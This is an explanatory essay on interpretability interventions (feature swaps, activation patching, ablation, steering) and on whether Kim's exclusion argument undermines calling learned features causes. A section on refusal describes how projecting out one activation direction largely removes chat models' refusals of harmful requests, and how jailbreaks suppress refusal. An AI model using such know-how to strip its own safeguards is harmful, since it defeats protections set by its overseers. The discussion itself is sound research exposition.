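# Interpretability interventions as evidence that learned features are causes

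## Features, levels and the exclusion worry

A neural network is a program trained by an automatic procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program does well at a task. Nobody writes down the steps a trained network uses to reach an answer, and the field of interpretability tries to recover them. One of its main methods is intervention, in which a researcher changes an internal state that seems to stand for something partway through a computation, lets the computation continue, and compares the new output with the original. If the output changes as predicted, the researcher may conclude that the internal state causes the behaviour. Philosophers have argued about conclusions of this kind for decades, mostly in relation to minds and brains. One well-known argument holds that a higher-level state, such as a wish, does not cause behaviour because the physical state underlying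 it is already a sufficient cause.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports a simple example. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model (a network that continues a text by predicting what comes next), the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found a pattern associated with it in the middle of the network. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the internal state unchanged, the answer became 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement ranked first in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and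 in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a model that correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

The researchers altered a long list of numbers. Those numbers, together with the others at the same stage of the computation, determine everything the network does next. The natural reading is that the network works out "spider" and that this intermediate result causes the 8, but it is not obvious what it adds to call "spider" a cause as well.

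### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each of the model's layers in turn reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Some parts of a layer move information between positions, and others work within a single position. Before the first layer, the stream holds little more than the token's identity. After the last layer, one matrix multiplication turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position for a given input.

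An activation is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. To find how much of a direction an activation contains, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. For example, the activation (3, 1, 2) contains 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6 of the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). A researcher who wants an amount of 5 adds 2.4 times the direction and gets (4.44, 2.92, 2). This doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to the direction. The spider experiment changed the amounts of two directions at once, at every token position. The researchers measured the amounts of "spider" and "ant", correcting for the overlap between the two directions, then swapped them and wrote the result back.

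Many researchers now suppose that concepts lie along directions spread over many neurons, the individual units of a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts how early work on image networks suggested that single neurons carry concepts such as "red" or "vertical edge". In larger networks, however, single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The directions are supposed to be nearly but not exactly at right angles to each other, which lets a network hold more concepts than it has neurons. This is called superposition.

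A direction counts as a candidate feature when the amount of it in an activation seems to represent something a person can name. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the internal thing that does the representing (which philosophers call the vehicle) and sometimes for what it represents (the content), such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An intervention acts on the vehicle, so the feature a researcher swaps is a measurable property of an activation, and the label "spider" is a hypothesis about its content. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

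How researchers choose the direction also matters. Some take differences between average activations, and others train a separate tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find a large dictionary of directions. Anthropic's researchers used a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, at each layer, it gives the direction in which a small push most raises that word's score, now or later in the text, on average over a thousand prompts. Because they chose these directions for their effect on what the model says, a link to its verbal reports is expected, as they acknowledge. The same directions also carry the unspoken steps of a calculation, which the method did not guarantee.

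### Supervenience and multiple realization

One kind of fact supervenes on another when there can be no difference of the first kind without a difference of the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of a Mona Lisa from a dot-matrix printer, where nobody can alter the picture while leaving every dot in place. A feature supervenes on an activation because its amount is a sum over the activation's entries, so two identical activations cannot differ in it. This follows from arithmetic, whereas the claim that mental states supervene on brain states is a serious philosophical thesis.

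An activation determines how much of a direction it has, but different activations can have the same amount. Both (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2.5, 7) have 2.6 of the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). This is an example of multiple realization, in which different lower-level states can each make the same higher-level state hold. The one that does so on a given occasion is called its realizer. Hilary Putnam made the point about minds in 1967. A human and a shark can both be hungry for fish, with different neural activity in each. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, expect this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* applies the point to pain in cats, octopuses and imaginary aliens.

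Multiple realization is a standard reason for refusing to identify a higher-level state with a lower-level one. If hunger were identical to the human neural state that realizes it, sharks could not be hungry. Likewise, if having 2.6 of this direction were identical to the activation (3, 1, 2), no other activation could have that amount. The argument is weaker for features than for hunger, however, because realizers of hunger may differ in anatomy and chemistry, whereas realizers of a feature at one layer differ only in the parts of the activation at right angles to the direction. Someone could fairly reply that the feature is nothing more than a component of each activation.

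### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, chiefly in his 1998 and 2005 books, used these ideas to argue against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend wholly on physical states without being identical to them. Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, gives a short version of the argument. Suppose a mental state M1, such as wanting a peach, seems to cause another mental state M2, such as deciding to reach for one. Let P1 and P2 be the physical states on which M1 and M2 supervene.

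1. Distinctness: M1 is not identical to P1.
2. Supervenience: M1 cannot differ without a difference in P1, nor M2 without a difference in P2, so that once P2 occurs, M2 occurs.
3. Causal sufficiency of the physical: P1 is enough to bring about P2.
4. No systematic overdetermination: an effect that has a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, apart from rare coincidences.

Therefore M1 does not cause M2.

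P1 is enough for P2, and P2 guarantees M2, so P1 is enough for M2. M1 occurs at the same moment as P1 but is distinct from it. If M1 also caused M2, then M2 would have two causes, and so would the result of every other wish that anyone acted on. Overdetermination does happen, as when lightning strikes a house at the moment a lit match drops into the garbage, but Kim found it incredible that every human action should be like that. If the exclusion premise ruled out only a second sufficient cause, M1 could still be an insufficient cause, so Kim has a version that rules out partial causes too. He also thought that a cause produces its effect, as a push does, which makes a second cause look superfluous. Philosophers who doubt that causation is production feel less pressure to exclude a second cause.

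The argument threatens any multiply realizable property, including those of biology and geology, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to minds. Blanchard argues that a close variant threatens even the claim that the firing of a gun killed someone, since the particles that make up the gun would seem to have caused the death already. Some philosophers take this breadth as a sign that the argument proves too much. Others think that the special sciences, such as psychology, need an account of how their properties can cause anything.

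Features fit the pattern closely. Let M1 be the amount of "spider" at a middle layer, P1 the activations at that layer across all positions, P2 the final activations and M2 the fact that 8 gets the highest score. For the brain, the claim that physical causes are sufficient rests on conservation laws and the record of neuroscience. For a network, it holds almost by construction, because the remaining layers are a fixed function of the activations they receive, so the same activations lead to the same scores however we describe them. Supervenience also holds, as above, because M1 and M2 are computed from P1 and P2. So anyone who wants features to be causes in their own right has to challenge distinctness or the ban on overdetermination.

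The main replies differ in what they deny:

- Identity theorists, such as Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, deny distinctness: every mental property is a physical property, so the two do not compete.
- Some emergentists deny supervenience: the new properties of a whole do not supervene on its parts.
- Interactionist dualists deny the causal sufficiency of the physical: distinct mental events do some of the work.
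- Compatibilists deny the ban on overdetermination where one cause necessitates the other, as when a boxer's fist and its knuckles both move the punching bag.
- List and Menzies (2009), in *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, deny that the ban holds across the board: if causes are difference-makers, whether the lower level excludes the higher varies from case to case.
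- Interventionists deny the ban because changing either M1 or P1 would change the behaviour.
- Defenders of a "dual explanandum" deny that M1 and P1 share an effect: the belief explains why someone hailed a cab, the neural details explain the exact wave of the arm.
- Epiphenomenalists deny none of the premises and accept that M1 causes nothing.

### From changing a feature to calling it a cause

Interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in a 2003 book, is the reply closest to laboratory practice. In its simplest form, it holds that X causes Y if some suitable manipulation of X would change Y. Forcing a barometer's needle down does not bring on a storm, so the needle does not cause storms, however well it predicts them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, apply this view to neural networks and explain why observation alone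 falls short. Researchers can often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact off a network's activations, but the network may not use that fact. They compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word. On the mainstream philosophical theories they cite, an activation pattern must carry information about something, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be able to misrepresent that thing in order to represent it. Probes provide evidence only about the first condition.

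Interventions are supposed to supply evidence of influence, and the inference behind them goes like this:

1. Changing feature F changes output Y.
2. What changes Y under intervention is a cause of Y.
3. So F is a cause of Y.

Changing a feature F can fail to show that F is a cause because of problems with the change itself. Since F supervenes on the activation, any manipulation of F also manipulates the activation that realizes it. Michael Baumgartner argues that this breaks the formal conditions on a proper intervention, and Woodward answers that the conditions should not require holding a state's own realizer fixed. A change can also be too large to be informative. Lindsey and colleagues found that bringing in the features of a place that was not a US state sometimes took a larger intervention than bringing in California's, and they suggest that such features "fit" less naturally into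 the mechanism that the Dallas prompt engages.

The inference can also fail if researchers mislabel the direction they move as F. The "spider" direction might overlap with the direction for "8", in which case swapping "spider" for "ant" would change the answer directly. Anthropic's researchers tested for this by swapping the answers themselves at different depths and comparing where each kind of swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network, as expected if the network determines the animal before the number of legs.

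The researchers then built a feature for the intermediate in a different way, by taking the average activation over prompts that imply the same intermediate and subtracting the average over all intermediates. Only about 10 to 15% of this feature's variance lay in a small set of Jacobian-lens directions. Swapping that small part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also held the lens directions at their original values. Someone who had swapped the whole feature could have truthfully reported that it controls the answer, even though most of it would have contributed little to that effect.

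### Lever, step in use, distinct cause

Even if the swap has neither problem, "F is a cause" can mean any of three things, which discussions of interpretability often conflate.

F is a lever for Y if setting F changes Y in a predictable way. Calling F a lever is a claim about what someone outside the network can do to it, and successful swaps support that claim directly, at whatever rate they succeed. In another of the Anthropic experiments, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the "lightning" direction during the user's message. The model reported a thought about lightning. Nothing in the unmodified run concerned lightning, so the result shows that the direction is a lever but doesn't show what the network would otherwise have computed.

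F is a step the network itself uses if, on ordinary inputs, the network computes F and later layers use it to compute Y. Intervening on F could change Y even if the network doesn't normally use F, just as a hand crank can turn an old car's engine but does nothing while the car is on the road. Researchers therefore also need to find the feature in the unmodified run, and in the right place. Opus 4.5 correctly answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and the lens readings for 21, 42 and 49 rise to the top in that order through the layers. Replacing activations at various depths also showed that the depths where these readings appear are the ones that matter for the answer. This is good evidence that the network uses these steps, though only for one sum.

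A feature can be present in the right place and still not cause a given output. The same researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages that the text never names. With a Spanish passage, the "Spanish" direction showed up at comparable rates whatever the task. When they swapped it for the French direction, the model named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were much the same across eight passages. So a feature can be used for naming a language but not for writing in it, and calling a feature a cause means little without specifying the output. Some other part of the activation presumably represents Spanish when the model writes it.

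F is a distinct cause if it causes Y and is not identical to the activation that realizes it. Kim's argument attacks only this one of the three claims. A feature can be a lever even if it is nothing over and above the activation, and an identity theorist can accept that "spider" is a step in use while holding that the step is the activation, or a component of it, under a convenient description. No swap can show whether the feature is a distinct cause, because Kim, an identity theorist and a compatibilist would all have predicted the 6. It might matter whether the effect stays the same whichever activation realizes the feature. This test reflects proportionality, the idea that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires. If a thousand different activations with the same amount of "spider" all lead to 8, the amount is a better candidate for the cause than any one of them, but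 it is a worse candidate if the answer varies with the rest of the activation.

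## Activation patching: what replacing an internal state shows

In the spider experiment, the researchers edited only two directions inside an activation. Activation patching, an older and less precise method, replaces a whole internal state, such as the output of one layer at one token position, with the state that the same network computed on a different input. It requires no prior guess about which direction represents what, so researchers often use it first to find out where in a network to look.

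### One patch, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model continues with "Rome". An experiment to find where the network holds the landmark could go like this:

1. Write a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in". The first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted prompt.
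2. Run the network on the clean prompt and save its internal states.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note how far the score for "Rome" lies above or below the score for "Paris".
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen location overwrite the state with the one from the clean run. The later layers compute on this mixture as they normally would.
5. Measure the gap between the two scores again, then repeat for other locations.

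Researchers call the scores logits and the gap between two answers' scores the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to other measures, partly because it is unaffected by anything that raises both scores equally, such as a part of the network that makes every city name more likely. Probabilities are harder to interpret because adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

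To compare locations, researchers usually express the result as a share of the distance between the two unpatched runs, where each term is the logit difference in that run:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 in the clean run and trails it by 2 in the corrupted run. If a patch brings the lead to 2.5, its effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so patching this one state restores three quarters of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

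A patch that only damages the network can also produce a sizable measured effect. If it disrupts the computation so much that both cities get the same score, the logit difference is 0 and the effect is 2/6, or 0.33, even though the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two scores separately. Research groups also use different denominators. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, divides by the original difference alone, so 1 means the patch has removed the preference. If a patch in the other direction cut the lead of "Rome" from 4 to 1, this convention would give 3/4, while dividing by the full distance would give 3/6.

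The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will pick out the parts of a network that represent one politician or the other. It will miss any part that represents the fact that the sentence is about a political leader, because that part is in the same state in both runs. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the network represents the language.

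### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The procedure above, called denoising, puts a clean state into a corrupted run to see whether the right answer comes back. The reverse, called noising, puts a corrupted state into a clean run to see whether the right answer disappears. If one clean state restores the answer, that state is sufficient for it, given everything else in the corrupted run. If one corrupted state removes the answer, the clean state it replaced was necessary, given everything else in the clean run.

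Restoring a clean state in a corrupted run and corrupting a state in a clean run can give different results. Suppose a component C produces the answer only when both A and B are in their clean states. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one ruins the answer. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either works, while corrupting either alone has no effect because the other is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves this for circuits in general and adds that most automated methods for finding circuits rely on corrupting states, so they tend to miss parts that can substitute for each other.

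Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early part copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, replacing either part's clean state with its corrupted one ruins the answer, but only putting the neuron's clean state into the corrupted run restores it. That state already contains the result of everything before it, so a patch can restore the answer without showing how the network computed the patched state.

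Copying the entire residual stream from the clean run at one layer, across all positions, always restores the clean answer exactly. This is the causal sufficiency that Kim's argument relies on, and it holds for any network and any behaviour. A patch is therefore informative only when it replaces a small part of the state.

### Ablation

In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with something meant to carry no relevant information. The simplest choice is zero, which requires no second prompt. But zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output even when its variation doesn't matter. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, which removes what varies between those inputs and keeps what they have in common. Resampling ablation uses the component's output on another input, chosen at random or to differ in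 a particular way, so noising is a form of resampling ablation.

The average can also be a state that the network never produces. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example of Nanda's in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no input produces. Resampling avoids this by giving the component a state that it takes on some input, although that state may not fit with the rest of the run.

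### Direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted the idea from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In a network, an edit to the prompt corresponds to the drug and an internal component to the aspirin.

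Their case study was gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. On the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They defined the total effect of the edit as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The direct effect is the change when the prompt has "man" but a component of the model keeps the value it had with "nurse". Activation patching measures the indirect effect, which is the change when the prompt still has "nurse" but the component takes the value it would have had with "man".

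A researcher can run the same network on both prompts and on any mixture of them, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Vig and colleagues applied activation patching to the attention heads of the smallest standard GPT-2. These are the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier positions in proportion to the attention weights they assign to them. On sentences where the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, changing the attention weights of 10 heads had as much effect as changing those of all 144.

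Later authors often define effects relative to the component instead of the prompt, so they use different terms. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call the result of an ordinary patch the component's total effect, because everything after the component can change in response. The direct effect is the result of the same patch when the researcher holds every other component at its original value. One experiment can therefore measure both the total effect of a component and what Vig and colleagues call the indirect effect of a word.

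### How GPT-2 chooses the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these tools in *Interpretability in the Wild* to trace one behaviour, indirect object identification, from input to output. They prompted GPT-2 small with text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 examples built from 15 templates and 100 first names, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so the grammar stayed the same but no name was the obvious answer.

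Researchers have used a technique called path patching to work backwards from the output. An ordinary patch affects everything later in the model, so it cannot show whether one head influences another directly or through a third. In path patching, researchers replace the output of one head, the sender, while freezing all the other heads at their original outputs, and record the input a chosen receiver gets. They then rerun the original prompt, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value.

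With the final scores as the receiver, patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused large drops in the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called these heads Name Movers. On average, they put 59% of their attention weight on the correct name. When the researchers simulated the heads reading other names, the name being read was among a head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They then made the Name Movers the receivers, found four heads that reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name, and traced the inputs of those four. This produced a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

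| Group | Heads | Role in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has already occurred |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
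| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they read |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy a name when the Name Movers are missing |

The most informative patches were to the S-Inhibition heads. Their output could identify the repeated name itself ("avoid John") or its place in the sentence ("avoid the second name"). The researchers built prompts that reversed one kind of information without the other, and patched in the heads' outputs from those prompts. The original logit difference in favor of "Mary" was 3.55. Reversing the name information reduced it to 1.77, reversing the position information took it to −0.99, and reversing both took it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The results roughly fit a sum in which position contributes 2.31 and the name 0.99, each changing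 sign when reversed. This comes close to showing that the heads' outputs carry two separate features.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the 26 with its average on the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original. But a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the original, so a circuit can score well on this test, which they called faithfulness, and still be missing parts. They called a circuit complete if removing any subset of its heads had about the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. Random subsets and whole groups passed, but a search for the worst cases found subsets where the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

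The circuit also led to a prediction that could be tested without patching. If the model avoids names that occur twice, repeating the right name too should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the share was 0.4%. I take this as better evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour than the 87% figure, since it involves no artificial states.

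Later work did not overturn the general outline of this circuit but gave reasons to doubt the numbers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads, and finds that the faithfulness score is highly sensitive to choices like this. The size of a circuit also depends on how much of the behaviour the researcher requires it to reproduce. In the standard model that *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) examines on the same task, 85% faithfulness takes 1,000 connections, 90% takes 4,000 and 95% takes 16,000.

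### Parts that take over for other parts

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They removed all three Name Movers at once, to check that they had not missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the right name to the output. They guessed that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

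McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They replaced the outputs of whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, replacing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some later parts of the network that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less after the replacement. In the middle layers, these two effects together made up for about 70% of the loss.

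Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied a great deal from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the removal. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling rather than from later parts compensating. The network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the final scores. Removing a head that agrees with the other heads makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division.

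Something similar may happen without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. In such a model, removing a layer's output would also remove the reason for the correction, so the ablation would understate how much the layer had written. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup Name Movers.

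### Missed causes and two kinds of overdetermination

Mueller explains that patching can miss causes when they are redundant. Interventions of this kind rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each rock is enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if either had thrown alone, so this test counts neither throw as a cause. Similarly, a researcher who ablates one component at a time can miss both members of a redundant pair.

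Backup heads are a slightly different case, which philosophers call preemption. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, the Name Movers perform the task in the intact network, and the backups take over only when the Name Movers are removed. Researchers can find a backup by removing the main component and then searching again. Mueller notes that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy in large language models, where the effects of several components usually add up, so that each makes a measurable difference. Searching for it would mean testing combinations of components, and there are too many to try them all. He also recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, since a component that produces the behaviour when switched on may be a cause even if removing it changes nothing.

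Kim rules out overdetermination between levels. The Name Movers and their backups are separate parts of one network, so a researcher can remove either group and leave the other in place. Nobody can remove the amount of "spider" from an activation without changing the activation, because the feature supervenes on it. The experiments that reveal backup heads therefore can't be done on a feature and its realizer, and evidence of redundancy between heads doesn't support the view that a feature and its activation both cause the answer. It doesn't count against Kim's premise either, as long as the redundancy is preemption, since an idle backup causes nothing on that occasion. Widespread simultaneous redundancy would be harder for him to accommodate, because training could produce it systematically rather than by coincidence.

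Mueller also warns that component A may affect B and B may affect the output while patching A leaves the output unchanged. For comparison, a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder did not cause the survival. Mueller studied a small model that continues numbered lists, in which an earlier circuit contained a feature for "the next number" with nothing feeding into it. When he measured effects on that feature instead of on the final answer, he found earlier features for particular numbers, for lists of numbers and for increasing sequences. A patch that has no effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the state.

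### What a successful patch licenses

Suppose that copying one state from the clean run into the Louvre run changes the answer from "Paris" back to "Rome". That state must differ between the two prompts, and later layers must respond to the difference in a way that favours "Rome". If corrupting the same state in the clean run also removes the answer "Rome", that is evidence that the unmodified network relies on that location. Restoring the state does not provide this evidence on its own.

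Neither result shows which information in the patched state produced the effect. Patching the whole state changes the landmark, the country, the language spoken there and anything else that differs between the Colosseum and the Louvre, and it replaces the realizer along with all its features. Wang and colleagues could separate name from position only because they built further prompts in which the two varied independently. Some researchers patch only a single direction, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a patch can succeed along a direction the network doesn't use for the concept. Others run many patches as interchange interventions, which compare the network with a proposed algorithm. With whole-state patches and one pair of prompts, the most specific conclusion possible is that this location matters for Rome versus Paris.

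## Steering: what setting a feature's value shows

Copying the Colosseum state into the Louvre run changed everything that differs between the two landmarks. Steering changes only one direction of an activation, so a successful result is evidence about that direction rather than the whole state. But the researcher has to choose in advance which direction to change and how far.

### Adding, clamping and projecting out

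Let h be an activation and v a direction of length one, so that v·h is the amount of v in h. Researchers use three basic operations:

- Adding: h′ = h + αv. This raises the amount by α, whatever it was before.
- Clamping: h′ = h + (c − v·h)v. This sets the amount to c.
- Projecting out, or directional ablation: h′ = h − (v·h)v. This sets the amount to zero.

The activation (3, 1, 2) contains 2.6 of the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and (5, 5, 0) contains 7. Adding 2.4 of the direction to each activation raises these amounts to 5 and 9.4. Clamping to 5 instead raises the first amount and lowers the second, so both end at 5. Projecting the direction out of (3, 1, 2) gives (1.44, −1.08, 2), which contains none of it.

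Adding a constant to a feature's value preserves the differences between inputs, whereas clamping the value erases them. The clamped value no longer depends on anything earlier in the network, which is close to what interventionists mean by setting a variable. The spider swap amounts to two clamps at once, giving each direction the value the other had.

Projecting out a direction has the same weakness as zeroing a component's output. If activations have a value of about 8 along the direction on ordinary requests and 12 on harmful ones, setting that value to 0 takes every activation outside the usual range.

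### Where the direction comes from

The simplest method is a difference in means. The researcher collects a set of texts that involve a concept and a set of texts that don't, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

The alternative is to steer with a feature from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, which learns its features without anyone naming the concepts first. Each feature has one list of numbers for reading how active it is and another for writing it back into the activation. Researchers use the second list to steer. A separate language model usually writes the feature's label by describing the texts on which the feature is active, so the label summarises when the feature occurs, not what happens when someone turns it up.

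A third approach is to train a direction to produce the desired output. Such a direction tends to have a strong effect, but because it was trained to have that effect, the effect is poor evidence that the network was already using the direction.

### The refusal direction

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction behind this behaviour in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless requests from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at each layer and at each token between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They tested these candidate directions on another 32 requests of each kind and kept the one that worked best, meaning that it stopped refusals when projected out, caused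 them when added, and otherwise changed little.

They then tested the chosen direction on new requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and projecting the direction out at every layer made them refuse far fewer. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list three benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

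The researchers had selected the direction for its effect on refusal, so some effect was expected, but testing it on new requests rules out a direction that worked only on the selection set. The size of the change is also reassuring, because they added exactly the difference between the two averages, which shifts a harmless request by about its distance from a typical harmful one. However, they added this difference at every token position and had measured it at only one.

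Later work, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of refusal across languages, casts doubt on the word "single" in the title. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, with infinitely many directions in each. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the request, and refusal, a few tokens later. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's training, can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The yoga reply gives danger as its reason, which would fit a direction that mixes harmfulness and refusal.

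*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague. The directions differed, though similar kinds of refusal had similar directions. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study traces this to a core of dictionary features that the kinds share, alongside other features that shape the style of the refusal. A researcher who tested only one direction and measured only how often the model refused would have had no reason to suspect that the other directions existed.

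### What a larger dose does

In 2024 Anthropic turned dictionary features in Claude 3 Sonnet up and down, and turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) then tested 29 features related to social bias and politics. It added each feature in amounts from −20 to 20 on the paper's scale and gave the model standard tests of knowledge and bias. Knowledge scores held up fairly well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell steeply beyond that. At the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

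Within the usable range, many effects matched the labels. Moving a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance from one end of the range to the other raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. Other effects did not match the labels. The anti-abortion feature also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration raised them by only 3.9%. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Anthropic attributes such results partly to the labels, which come from the texts where a feature is active.

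A large dose can produce a behaviour that the feature doesn't normally produce, for several reasons. One is that directions overlap. If a second direction overlaps with the first by 0.1, adding 3 units of the first adds only 0.3 of the second, which later layers may ignore. Adding 50 units adds 5 of the second, perhaps as much as ordinary text ever produces, and the model may then act on the second concept. With thousands of nearly perpendicular directions, a large dose of one adds a little of many others.

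Steering may also make a model lose track of the question through rescaling, which accounts for part of self-repair too. If a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of size 100 to an activation of size 10, the total has size about 100.5. Once the network divides the stream by its size, everything the activation already contained, including information about the question, is about a tenth as large as before. Anthropic suggests that adding a constant may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model, which later layers were not trained to handle.

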